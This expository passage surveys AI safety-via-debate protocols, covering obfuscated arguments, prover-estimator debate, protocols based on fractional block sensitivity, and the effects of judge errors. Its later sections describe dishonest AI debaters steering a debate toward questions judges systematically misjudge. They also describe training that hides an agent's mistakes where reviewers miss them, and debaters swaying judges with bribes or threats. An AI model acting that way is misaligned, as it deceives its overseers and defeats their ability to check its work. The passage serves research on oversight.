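One might hope to expand only the disputed part of an argument. Alice writes the argument in steps that AI systems can judge, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice expands it into steps that a person can check, Bob picks one of those, and a person checks it. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000, the full human-checkable version has a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000. With five levels, she would write 5,000 steps instead of $10^{15}$.

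But this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. If one of Alice's 1,000 steps is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob doesn't know which to expand, and checking them all takes a million lines again.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting Bob test whether Alice can settle such claims. If she says RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, he can multiply two secret primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. Since he knows the factors, he can catch a false answer. The slides for the 2024 talk show a similar exchange. One debater claims it can reverse the one-way function behind Bitcoin, and the code fails on test inputs supplied by the other.

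The test works only if Bob can make planted questions that Alice can't tell from real ones, and sometimes he can't. For example, a standard cryptographic puzzle is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into one fixed output, and Bob can't produce solved examples without solving the puzzle himself. If the output can vary, he can scramble an input of his choice and use the result as the target output.

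A commenter on the post asked why the fresh copy wouldn't just answer "I don't know". The reply was that the judge would need some guarantee that the two questions are equally hard, and that Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state one in a useful form.

### Knowledge that comes without an argument

Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data. Debate checks knowledge of the first kind. The second kind includes the confidence of experts who can't write out an argument, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse.

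Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of an AI system's lead over people is likely to be of the second kind. They also use the extended Church–Turing thesis, but to question the 2018 picture of a debater that solves PSPACE problems. If ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate every physical machine, even a vastly superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE problems. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general, and they think this is probably because it has learned which cases nature produces.

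This is a good reason to doubt that PSPACE describes what future systems will be able to do. It is a weaker objection to doubly-efficient debate, whose honest debaters need only polynomial time. But those protocols require a written argument, which may not exist for learned knowledge.

Some learned facts are still easy to check. In the formal model, the oracle also covers search results, sensor readings and other observations, so a laboratory measurement could settle a dispute about a protein's shape in one query, though an expensive one. A regularity spread over many examples is harder to check. Suppose a model has learned from a million patient records that a pattern in blood tests usually precedes kidney failure. If Alice had the records, she could list them with a running count, and a doctor would need to read only the one that Bob disputed. But training leaves the model with adjusted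 weights instead of a list, and those weights also reflect everything else in its training data. Even with the list, someone would have to judge whether the pattern will hold for the next patient.

Barnes and Christiano see two options for knowledge of this kind. Developers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or they could find grounds to trust what a model has learned without checking each answer by debate. Barnes and Christiano were considering approaches to the second option, such as learning the prior, and thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably teach more about it than experiments with people. Without such grounds, an honest Alice who knows the right answer only from experience has no transcript to write, so she cannot win under the rules of doubly-efficient debate.

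## Debate over arguments that survive small errors

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write everything out, so it works only for arguments short enough to write. Longer arguments need the older method, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and the debate follows one of them. Two protocols keep that method but allow only arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in the claims beneath them. The first, prover-estimator debate, appeared in June 2025, and its designers corrected it in July 2026. The second, a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, followed in October 2026.

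### Odds in place of a refutation

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that her claims are true instead of looking for the flaw. The rules penalize him for inaccurate probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
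3. She splits the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "all must hold" or "a majority must hold", turns answers to the subclaims into a verdict on the claim.
4. Bob gives odds for the subclaims, and a trusted random draw turns the odds into an answer for each one. The rule then yields a verdict of 1 or 0.
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of this amount. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
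6. Alice picks one subclaim and carries it, with Bob's probability for it, into the next round.
7. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgement takes the place of the random verdict.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random answer, drawn using Bob's first probability, matches hers. At the end, an isolated copy of Alice supplies the passage that the person judges, so Alice can't adapt the passage to the debate.

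Suppose Alice correctly claims that a bridge design is safe, and a dishonest Bob gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Alice says "too low" and names three tests, at least two of which the design must pass. If Bob gives each test a 90% chance of passing and treats them as independent, outcomes drawn from his probabilities support the claim 97% of the time, and Alice gains about 0.67 of the stake on average. To stay consistent with his 30%, he would have to give each test a chance of about 36%. Alice then picks one of the tests, says "too low" again, and continues until a person confirms a claim that Bob has called unlikely.

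Bob can still make Alice lose some rounds. If he gives all three tests 0%, the verdict goes against her, and she loses 0.30 of that round's stake. But he is then certain of something false, and the next round's stake is much larger. In one setting of the 2025 version, the stakes rise eightyfold each round, so a single late correction outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses.

### Why obfuscation stops paying

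Alice's false claim that RSA-2048 is prime shows how the rules handle an error that nobody can locate. Bob runs a primality test and gives her claim a probability of 0%. She splits it into two subclaims, that there is no factor in the lower part of the range and none in the upper part. She places the boundary so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side.

Bob can't tell which of the two subclaims is false, but he doesn't need to. He gives each a 50% chance of being true and adds that they can't both be true. Every draw from these probabilities then makes one subclaim false, so the verdict is always "not prime", which agrees with the 0% he gave to "prime". Alice has to pick one subclaim and say whether 50% is too high or too low. She can't tell which one is false either, so her guess gains her nothing on average.

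Splitting the range further doesn't help Alice. After ten halvings, the range in dispute is one of 1,024 that seem equally likely to hold the factor, and Bob says with 99.9% confidence that it doesn't. If Alice says his confidence is too low, she gains 1/1024 of the stake in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1023/1024 of it in the other, so her expected gain is zero. In the older protocol she would have won almost all of these debates, because Bob had to name the right range to beat her.

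The calculation assumes that Alice can't tell Bob's odds from the truth. If she knew where the factor was and Bob didn't, she would pick that range and say "too high", and he would lose heavily. The protocol therefore assumes that both debaters have similar knowledge.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the completeness theorem, an honest Alice has a strategy that guarantees her a minimum average payoff against any Bob, however much computing power he has. In the 2025 version, this minimum is $(1-\varepsilon)/n$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in Bob's odds that Alice may let pass. The theorem requires that Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and that her argument is stable.

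Stability is necessary because otherwise Bob could spread a large error so thinly that Alice could never gain from it. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps that must all hold. Bob can put the claim at 37% and each step at 99.9%, because $0.999^{1000}$ is about 0.37. His probabilities are consistent, and he is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point on any step Alice picks. If that step also depends on 1,000 parts, he can be wrong by about a millionth on each. The stakes rise only eightyfold per round, which is too little to make up for errors that shrink a thousandfold.

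The soundness theorem covers dishonest play. Whatever strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff, in the 2025 statement, to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{n}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With $n=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an honest Alice receives at least 0.00095 per debate. An Alice who is right 60% of the time receives at most 0.0006 plus the margin, so honesty pays if $\eta$ is below 0.00035. Soundness doesn't require stability, so Bob can hold her payoff down even if her argument is fragile or obfuscated. The developer can see this happening, since Alice's average payoff stays below the honest minimum.

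Together, the two theorems describe a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other (Bob) responds to it. In the 2025 version, if the two conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than $1-4\varepsilon$ in every such equilibrium, which is more than 80% for $\varepsilon=0.05$. This guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so she may still be wrong on a particular one.

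### Bob has to outspend Alice

Bob's odds come at a high computational price. In the corrected version, he needs a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, $d$ is the number of rounds, and $n$ and $\eta$ are as before. Each gate in the circuit may call Alice's own strategy, so the formula measures how many times more computation he needs than she does. The 2025 version had $2^{2q}$ in place of $2^{3q}$.

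The exponential factor arises because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers to the $q$ subclaims. With five subclaims there are 32 combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million. The margin $\eta$ also has to be well below $1/n$, since the honest payoff is only about $1/n$. For $q=5$, $d=3$, $n=1000$ and $\eta=0.0001$, the formula gives about $1.5\times10^{17}$, ignoring constant factors. The 2025 theorem split claims into many more subclaims. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a human-checkable argument of length $n^2$, its formula gives roughly 12,800 subclaims per split, and $2^{3q}$ would then have more than 11,000 digits.

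The factor doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the question, which is what matters in complexity theory, but practical use would depend on Bob doing far better than the bound. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them apart from the true answers. After about $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections, she can't gain more than $\delta$ in a round. But every correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. So the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

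This still improves on the older protocol, in which Bob might need to factor a 617-digit number, but the gap between the two debaters has to favour Bob.

### The correction of July 2026

The designers corrected the definition of stability. The 2025 version used Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for earlier ones, and carried these probabilities into the next round.

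The RSA-2048 example shows how this can fail. Bob gives the first subclaim 50%, and the random draw labels it true. To keep the verdict at "not prime", he must now give the second subclaim 0%. But the draw gave no information about the second subclaim, which is as likely to be true as before. Alice picks it, says "too low", and gains half the stake on average, even though she can't locate the flaw in her own argument.

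Bob's probability for a subclaim therefore has to be right for that subclaim on its own. This constrains a dishonest Bob much less, because he can keep the error on each subclaim small but make the errors happen together. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim and a majority decides. A dishonest Bob gives each of the 66 studies a 10% chance of being wrong. The claim fails only if at least 17 of them are wrong, which happens less than once in a thousand draws if the errors are independent. But Bob can instead say there is a 39% chance that 17 randomly chosen studies are all wrong, and that otherwise none is. Each study is still wrong 10% of the time, but the verdict is now wrong 39% of the time.

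Under the 2025 definition, this majority vote was very stable, because the definition allowed only errors that barely coincide. A definition based on each subclaim alone has to count the 39%. Stability in this second sense is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied, and the October 2026 protocol is based on that equivalence.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

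Fractional block sensitivity ($\rho$) measures how much a conclusion can magnify errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with some small probability, the conclusion can be wrong with up to $\rho$ times that probability. In the example with 99 studies, a 10% chance of error became 39%, so $\rho$ is about 3.9. With the same two-thirds majority, $\rho$ approaches 4 as the number of studies grows.

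The standard way to calculate it is to give every subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \;:\; t_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every set } B \text{ of errors that reverses the conclusion}\Big\}.$$

| What Alice claims | Smallest errors that reverse it | Weights | $\rho$ |
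|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority decides | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it, and a majority decides | Any one of the 50 | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| A drug works, because the trial data are genuine and at least two of three replications succeeded (she says all three did) | The data, or any two replications | 1 for the data, ½ for each replication | 2.5 |
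| All 20 steps of a chain hold | Any one step | 1 for each step | 20 |
| One named step of the chain fails, so the conclusion does too | That step | 1 for that step | 1 |

The same 99 studies can support a sturdy argument or a fragile one, depending on how many favor Alice's side. A chain of $q$ steps that must all hold has $\rho=q$. But an argument that the chain is broken, and that shows where, is the sturdiest possible.

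### Bob samples instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, presents a protocol in which the developer sets a limit on $\rho$ before the debate.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. If these answers don't imply her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates $\rho$ for this split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
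4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
5. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with that judgement.

In the drug example, Bob picks the trial data with probability 40% and each replication with probability 20%. If Alice is lying about the data or about two replications, he has a 40% chance, or $1/2.5$, of picking a lie.

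Bob doesn't know any of the answers in this example. The weights depend only on the rule and on what Alice has claimed, and that is enough to prove that he catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ in each run:

1. Suppose Alice's current claim is false. If her subclaims don't imply it or her split is too fragile, she loses at once, so assume that she passes both checks.
2. Compare her answers with the true ones. At least one must differ, because under the agreed rule the true answers would lead to the true conclusion.
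3. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the conclusion. The set of wrong answers is therefore one of the sets that must have a total weight of at least 1.
4. The total weight of all subclaims is at most $\rho$. Bob picks by weight, so he lands on a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.
5. Alice must now defend this wrong answer, which puts her back where she started, one level further down. If this happens at all $d$ levels, she reaches the human judge with a false claim and loses.

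The probability of landing on a wrong answer all $d$ times is at least $(1/\rho)^d$. This bound holds however Alice chose her answers, even if she has unlimited computing power.

An honest Alice wins every run if her claim is true, she can answer all the subclaims, and she can split the claim in a way that stays under the limit. She passes every check, and she has correctly answered any subclaim Bob picks. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, Bob should follow the sampling rule whatever Alice does, and with enough runs she will almost certainly lose.

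| | Prover-estimator debate | The 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give odds that Alice can't tell from the truth | Find the weights and pick at random |
| Bob's computation | Far more than Alice's | Independent of Alice's |
| What honest play achieves | Best for Alice if she commits first and Bob responds | Best for both, whatever the other does |
| Guarantee covers | An average over many questions | Each question separately |

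Bob's task here is so simple that it hardly requires a powerful AI system. A short program could do it for a majority vote, though the calculation may be harder for a complicated rule because the number of sets of errors to consider can grow exponentially with $q$. In either case, the protocol benefits little from having an equally capable opponent, which was the original reason for using two debaters. Irving and colleagues wanted Bob to follow Alice's argument and see where it was wrong, but in the 2026 protocol he only needs to see how its parts fit together.

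Chen, Kalai and Xi's single-prover protocols for robust computations use a similar idea. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that their condition corresponds to the case where Bob gives every subclaim equal weight. But their protocols need the whole computation fixed at the start, while Alice can invent her splits during the debate.

### What the sampling costs

With $\rho=4$, three rounds and 99 subclaims in each split, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. Over 190 runs, Bob has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The full tree has $99^3$, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

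| Method | Answers the debaters write | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim at the bottom | 970,299 | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 970,299 or more | 1 |
| 190 runs of the 2026 protocol | At most 56,430 | 190 |

In each run, Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, so 190 runs need at most 56,430 answers. With this protocol she writes about 94% less, but the judge must make 189 more judgements than in doubly-efficient debate. The protocol is therefore most useful when the argument is too long to write out, and less useful when human time is the scarcest resource.

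The number of runs Bob needs grows quickly with depth. With the same splits and ten rounds, the tree would have about $9\times10^{19}$ claims at the bottom, too many to write out. Bob's chance of success in each run would be 1 in 1,048,576, so he would need about 3.1 million runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is far fewer than the number of claims, but each run ends with a question to a person. As long as the splits have the same width and the same $\rho$, the number of runs grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of claims.

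Reducing $\rho$ greatly lowers the number of runs needed for deep trees, because that number is multiplied by $\rho$ with each round. At ten rounds, a limit of 2 would mean about 3,000 runs rather than 3.1 million. But a lower limit also excludes more honest arguments. In the example of the 99 studies, a limit of 2 would require at least 98 of them to support the claim.

Limiting $\rho$ alone doesn't make obfuscated arguments harmless. Alice's two-way split of the RSA-2048 range has $\rho=2$ at every step, which almost any limit would allow. She could keep splitting for a thousand rounds, and Bob would catch her in only one run out of $2^{1000}$. The protocol therefore also fixes the depth in advance. If the debate ended after a few rounds, Alice would still be claiming that some vast range contains no factor, and a person would have to judge that claim directly.

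### Why no protocol of this kind does better

Li and co-authors also prove that Bob's random picks are close to the best that anyone can do. They fix a claim and all its splits, each with a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and can consult $m$ human judgements. They show that two possible sets of human judgements lead to opposite conclusions, but the checker's behaviour differs between them with probability at most $m/\rho^d$.

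In the example of the 99 studies, a checker reads one of the 66 supporting studies. However it chooses, even at random, there is a set of 17 that it has at most a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of reading from. If an adversary makes exactly those 17 wrong, the conclusion is false, but the checker notices only if it reads one of them. With $d$ levels of claims, the adversary does the same at each level, and the chances multiply.

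To give the right answer with probability at least 95% in both cases, the checker needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ human judgements, which is 58 for $\rho=4$ and $d=3$. The protocol uses about 190, so no other protocol could reduce the number of judgements by more than a factor of about three. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore calls the protocol instance-optimal, meaning that it is close to the best possible for each individual argument, not only for the hardest one.

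The theorem counts the judgements that Bob predicts along with those that people give. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from a person, but the bound still applies because Bob predicts people's answers throughout the transcript to find the faulty line.

This result rests on assumptions that real arguments may not meet. Every claim at the bottom of the tree must depend on a different question. If all 99 steps in a chain depend on the same question, one answer settles the chain, although its sensitivity is 99. Human judgement must also be a black box, so that one answer reveals nothing about any other. Real human judgements have patterns. A reader who finds one clause of a contract misleading will probably find a nearly identical clause misleading too, and a checker who knew the patterns could do better.

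There are still a few possible ways past the limit. Alice could find another argument for the same claim with a lower $\rho$, since the bound applies to a particular tree. Researchers could build some structure of human judgement into the rules, although the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE would need something like the source code of that judgement. Bob might also exploit Alice's limits, as he does when he asks a fresh copy of her a planted question whose answer he knows. Li and co-authors raise the last two possibilities as open questions and give no protocol for either.

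### Whether extra evidence can make an argument sturdy

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a theorem on strengthening fragile arguments. If each human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can make the argument stable by replacing each judgement with a majority vote over its evidence. The construction follows a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

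The theorem used the 2025 definition, under which errors rarely coincide. Fractional block sensitivity gives a much less encouraging result. The chain of 20 steps has $\rho=20$ without witnesses. If five witnesses support each step and a majority of them must be right, Alice can defend a chain with one false step by lying about only three of the 100 witnesses. Bob then has a 3 in 100 chance of picking one of those three, so the sensitivity rises from 20 to about 33. Even if all five of the false step's witnesses are wrong, his chance is 5 in 100, the same 1 in 20 as without witnesses.

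Extra witnesses protect against random errors, such as a machine's faults, but a dishonest Alice puts all her errors in one place. Extra witnesses make an argument more robust only if a false conclusion would require errors in a large share of it, as in the vote over 66 studies.

Independence is also hard to establish. Three studies that share a dataset look like three pieces of evidence but may be closer to one. The prover-estimator debate proposal acknowledges that no number of questions to the human oracle can verify independence, because independence depends on how the evidence came about. The judge would need to already know where the evidence came from or hear a further debate about it.

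Computer scientists can spread one error over a whole argument, but their method needs a judge whose workings can be inspected. Drucker calls a debate stable if, when the right answer is "no", the second debater can force a transcript that differs in a fixed share of its symbols from every transcript that wins for the first debater. He makes ordinary debates stable by having the debaters encode their statements with an error-correcting scheme designed for conversations over a noisy line, which works even when nearly a quarter of the symbols are corrupted. The resulting debate is only slightly longer than the circuit that describes the judge. A judge can then check a few random bits and probably notice that something is wrong.

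The method works for any problem in PSPACE, including those in which everything depends on one step, but the judge has to be an explicit circuit, and we don't have human judgement in that form. Algebra could create the redundancy instead, as it does in interactive proofs, but it would produce subclaims about human judgement that nobody can answer. Prover-estimator debate excludes such subclaims by requiring that Alice can answer every subclaim she raises.

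### Which questions have sturdy arguments

Li and co-authors defend the restriction to arguments that survive small errors as good practice. If every step of an argument relies on fuzzy human judgement and one wrong step would reverse the conclusion, they think people should distrust the argument anyway. In their example, an AI agent doing social science research says that a modelling assumption is justified because 50 of 99 published papers support it, and a reader would be right to be unconvinced. Researchers who combine many studies into one estimate apply a similar test by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the result changes.

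In 2020, Barnes and Christiano raised the opposite concern, that many decisions people need help with may have no robust argument on either side. The restriction would then leave the judge without an answer.

An argument might be fragile for two reasons. It may be a close call, like the 50 papers out of 99. Excluding close calls usually does little harm, because if two transit plans are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The argument may also fail if any one of its parts fails. A contract is sound only if no clause spoils it, and a program is secure only if no line lets an attacker in. In these cases a mistake can do great harm, and the honest debater's argument has to be a long chain of steps.

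For weakest-link questions, the 2026 protocol makes it much easier to check a claim that there is a flaw than a claim that there is none. If Alice says that a contract of 10,000 clauses is bad, she names the clause, $\rho$ is 1, and a person reads it. If she says that the contract is sound, $\rho$ is 10,000. Splitting the contract in stages doesn't help, since four levels of ten parts each also give $10^4$. Bob would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie, so reading the whole contract would be quicker. A developer could therefore use the protocol to reward systems that find flaws, but not to certify that there are none.

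Short chains need few runs, however. Suppose a recommendation depends on three premises that must all hold, and each premise rests on a two-thirds majority of many independent findings. The sensitivities of these two steps are 3 and 4, so Bob has at least a 1 in 12 chance of catching a false recommendation in each run, and 35 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Much ordinary reasoning may have this form, with a few indispensable premises and plenty of evidence for each, but nobody has measured how much.

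Fragile arguments are also less suspect when their steps are exact. One wrong line invalidates a mathematical proof, yet people trust proofs because they can check each line with near certainty. Doubly-efficient debate handles a proof well if Alice can write all of it. The claim that a large piece of software has no exploitable weakness is harder, because one flaw refutes it and a full argument for it may have far more steps than the debaters can write.

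## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

Every protocol so far ends with a question to a person, and the proofs need that person's answer to be right. Doubly-efficient debate lets people disagree, but it treats the share who say "yes" as the truth, so it doesn't help when most of them are wrong. Judges can make three kinds of error:

- A *random* error is a slip that the judge might not repeat.
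- A *systematic* error is one that the judge makes every time, such as a common misconception.
- A *provoked* error happens because of what a debater does. The debater either steers the debate to a question that the judge gets wrong or talks the judge into a wrong answer.

### Ten wrong answers among 1,024

The debate about primes below 1,024 can end at any of 1,024 numbers, and the judge then decides whether that number is prime. Suppose the judge is wrong about ten of these numbers, or roughly 1%.

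If the judge's errors are random, the verdict is wrong in about 1% of debates, whichever path the debaters take. A majority vote over three debates reduces this to about 0.03%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that an AI system trained by debate is safe, predicts that random errors will average out during training and treats only systematic ones as a concern.

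Now suppose the judge always gets the same ten numbers wrong, mistaking seven composite numbers, including 1,001, for primes and three primes, including 997, for composites. If Bob tosses a coin at each split, the debate still reaches one of these numbers only about 1% of the time. But if Bob knows the judge's errors, he can reach one every time, because he chooses the half at every split, and so he can get a wrong verdict in every debate. For example, Alice honestly claims 172 primes, Bob leads her to 997, she says it is prime, and the judge rules against her.

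Alice can avoid losing only by claiming a false total. If she claims 176, which is the true count of 172 plus the seven composites the judge accepts as prime minus the three primes the judge rejects, she can defend every number Bob leads her to. The 2018 theorem still holds, but optimal play now gives the judge's count of primes. An error of four may not matter in a count, but where one answer decides everything, as in the contract example, a single misreading is enough to make the result wrong.

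Adding judges helps only if most of them are right. The majority of five independent judges is wrong about 16% of the time if each has a 30% chance of error, but about 84% of the time if 70% of people share a misconception. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes in 2018 as one remedy for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's prior beliefs. They also suggested giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and identifying questions that people can't judge confidently.

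A model trained to imitate the human judge adds another source of error. The safety case sketch therefore needs two limits, one on people's systematic errors about the world and one on the model's systematic errors about people. If people are wrong about ten questions and the model mispredicts their answers to another ten, a debater can exploit twenty. The sketch leaves open how low the error has to be.

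### Whether a wider gap helps a debater find the errors

Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. The prime example suggests measuring that threshold by how the judge does on the worst question a debater can reach, rather than by average accuracy. Stronger debaters can reach more questions. If a judge is 99.9% accurate, a debate with 32 possible final questions has about a 3% chance of containing one the judge gets wrong. With 1,024 final questions the chance is about 64%, and with a million there will be about a thousand errors.

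Stronger debaters are also better at predicting the judge. Honest debaters need this skill in doubly-efficient debate, but dishonest debaters can use it to work out where people make mistakes.

Training can lead a debater to exploit these errors even if the debater never looks for them. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes those 90, reviewers will catch none of the remaining ten.

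But a wider gap can also help the honest debater, Alice, at least in protocols where she chooses how to split the argument. A stronger Alice may find a split that ends in questions people answer reliably.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open which computations debate could still verify when the human oracle makes mistakes. In one version of the problem, the oracle may err on any subset of the questions up to a limited size. In the other, the subset is random, but the wrong answers can be anything.

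An honest debater can lose even if the judge's errors fall at random. Suppose Alice writes a correct argument of 10,000 lines, each of which needs a human judgement, and the judge will always misjudge a random one line in 1,000. The chance that her argument contains no such line is about 0.005%. If Bob can predict the judge's errors, he can therefore almost always find a correct line to challenge successfully.

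The 2026 protocol based on fractional block sensitivity suggests a partial defence. A developer could make Bob's random draw for him, so that he could no longer steer the debate. But Alice would still decide how to split the claim and which subclaims to lie about, so she could put her false answers above questions that the judge gets wrong.

### A judge who reasons well but reads little

The judge can reach a wrong verdict without misjudging any single fact. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this mathematically. In its "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each argument, but hears only $N$ arguments from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better.

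If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. But with $N+1$ relevant features, the judge can be completely wrong in the worst case, and for some questions the average error is ½ on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a design is safe only if it passes ten checks, and the judge initially gives each check an independent, even chance of passing. The design passes all ten, but each debater may make only three arguments. Alice reveals that three checks passed, while Bob reveals irrelevant facts. The judge now thinks all ten passed with probability $1/2^7$, or 0.8%. The judge is therefore more than 99% sure that the design is unsafe, even though every statement was true and every calculation was correct.

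The judge mistakenly treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. If any check had failed, Bob would have revealed it immediately, so his silence is strong evidence that all ten passed. A judge who reasoned this way would need only one round. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their judge ignores the debaters' strategy. They also think that general claims the opponent can refute, such as "all ten checks passed", are critical to making debate work, though their simple model leaves them out.

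They describe two other ways for a debate to go wrong. In an unstable debate, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. In a distracting one, the dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and the honest debater has to use one or more arguments to explain the fix.

Their model also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Passing the test proves little, however, since in the example with ten checks the judge's final belief is 0.8% whoever speaks first.

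A judge with a biased starting belief might fail in these ways routinely. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying such judges but don't analyse them. They also point out that a debater could sway the judge with threats or bribes it can't follow through on, as long as the judge believes them.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The post changes the rules in Bob's favour by letting him replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total.

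With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, Bob may change ten of the 1,024 answers about primes. If Alice falsely claims that there are at least 180 primes and the judge wrongly accepts ten composite numbers as prime, the judge's count is 182. Bob corrects those ten answers, the count falls to 172, and Alice loses.

Honest claims need a margin for error. If there are 172 primes and Alice claims exactly 172, Bob can win by changing one answer. If the judge makes no errors, Alice can safely claim that there are at least 162, because Bob can lower the count by at most ten. If the judge also wrongly rejects ten primes, Bob can bring the count down to 152. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Like the protocols that exclude fragile arguments, this one protects against lies by giving up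 some true answers.

UK AISI points out that this guarantee has a serious gap because the fraction depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but if trained debaters take every final question from that 1%, people will be wrong every time even though the assumption holds. A developer could instead collect the questions that trained debaters raise and measure errors on those. But people may never have met questions like these, and the questions may change as the debaters keep learning.

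Another problem is that Bob has to fix his choices in advance, since otherwise he could reject whichever answers hurt him in a particular debate. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to reject each question, resetting it each time. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions can show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal beforehand, and the post leaves open how to avoid this.

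A commenter on the post worried that Bob might reject every answer relevant to a debate, since the questions about one topic, such as a contract, would easily fit within 1% of everything people might be asked. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when nobody knows the right answers. One person suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this "isn't amazing". It would set $\varepsilon$ by how much lost progress the developer will tolerate rather than by what is safe.

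The safety case sketch mentions a simpler option of letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This covers only known errors. According to the sketch, moral and emotional bias should be less common in AI research than elsewhere, but cognitive biases and reasoning failures are still likely.

### What misjudged debates do to learning

Wrong verdicts can also mislead a system that learns from them. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who must learn the judge's standard from verdicts alone, and they count each wrong answer the debaters propose as a mistake. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best learner can't avoid when every verdict is right, and $k$ the number of misjudged debates. For every $d$, they construct a problem in which any learner makes on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

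With $d=50$, the construction has one yes-or-no question and 200 possible arguments. Exactly one argument convinces the judge if the right answer is "yes", and none does if it is "no". Each debate can try two arguments, so if the judge's verdicts are correct, the learner tries all 200 in 100 debates and makes 50 mistakes while guessing.

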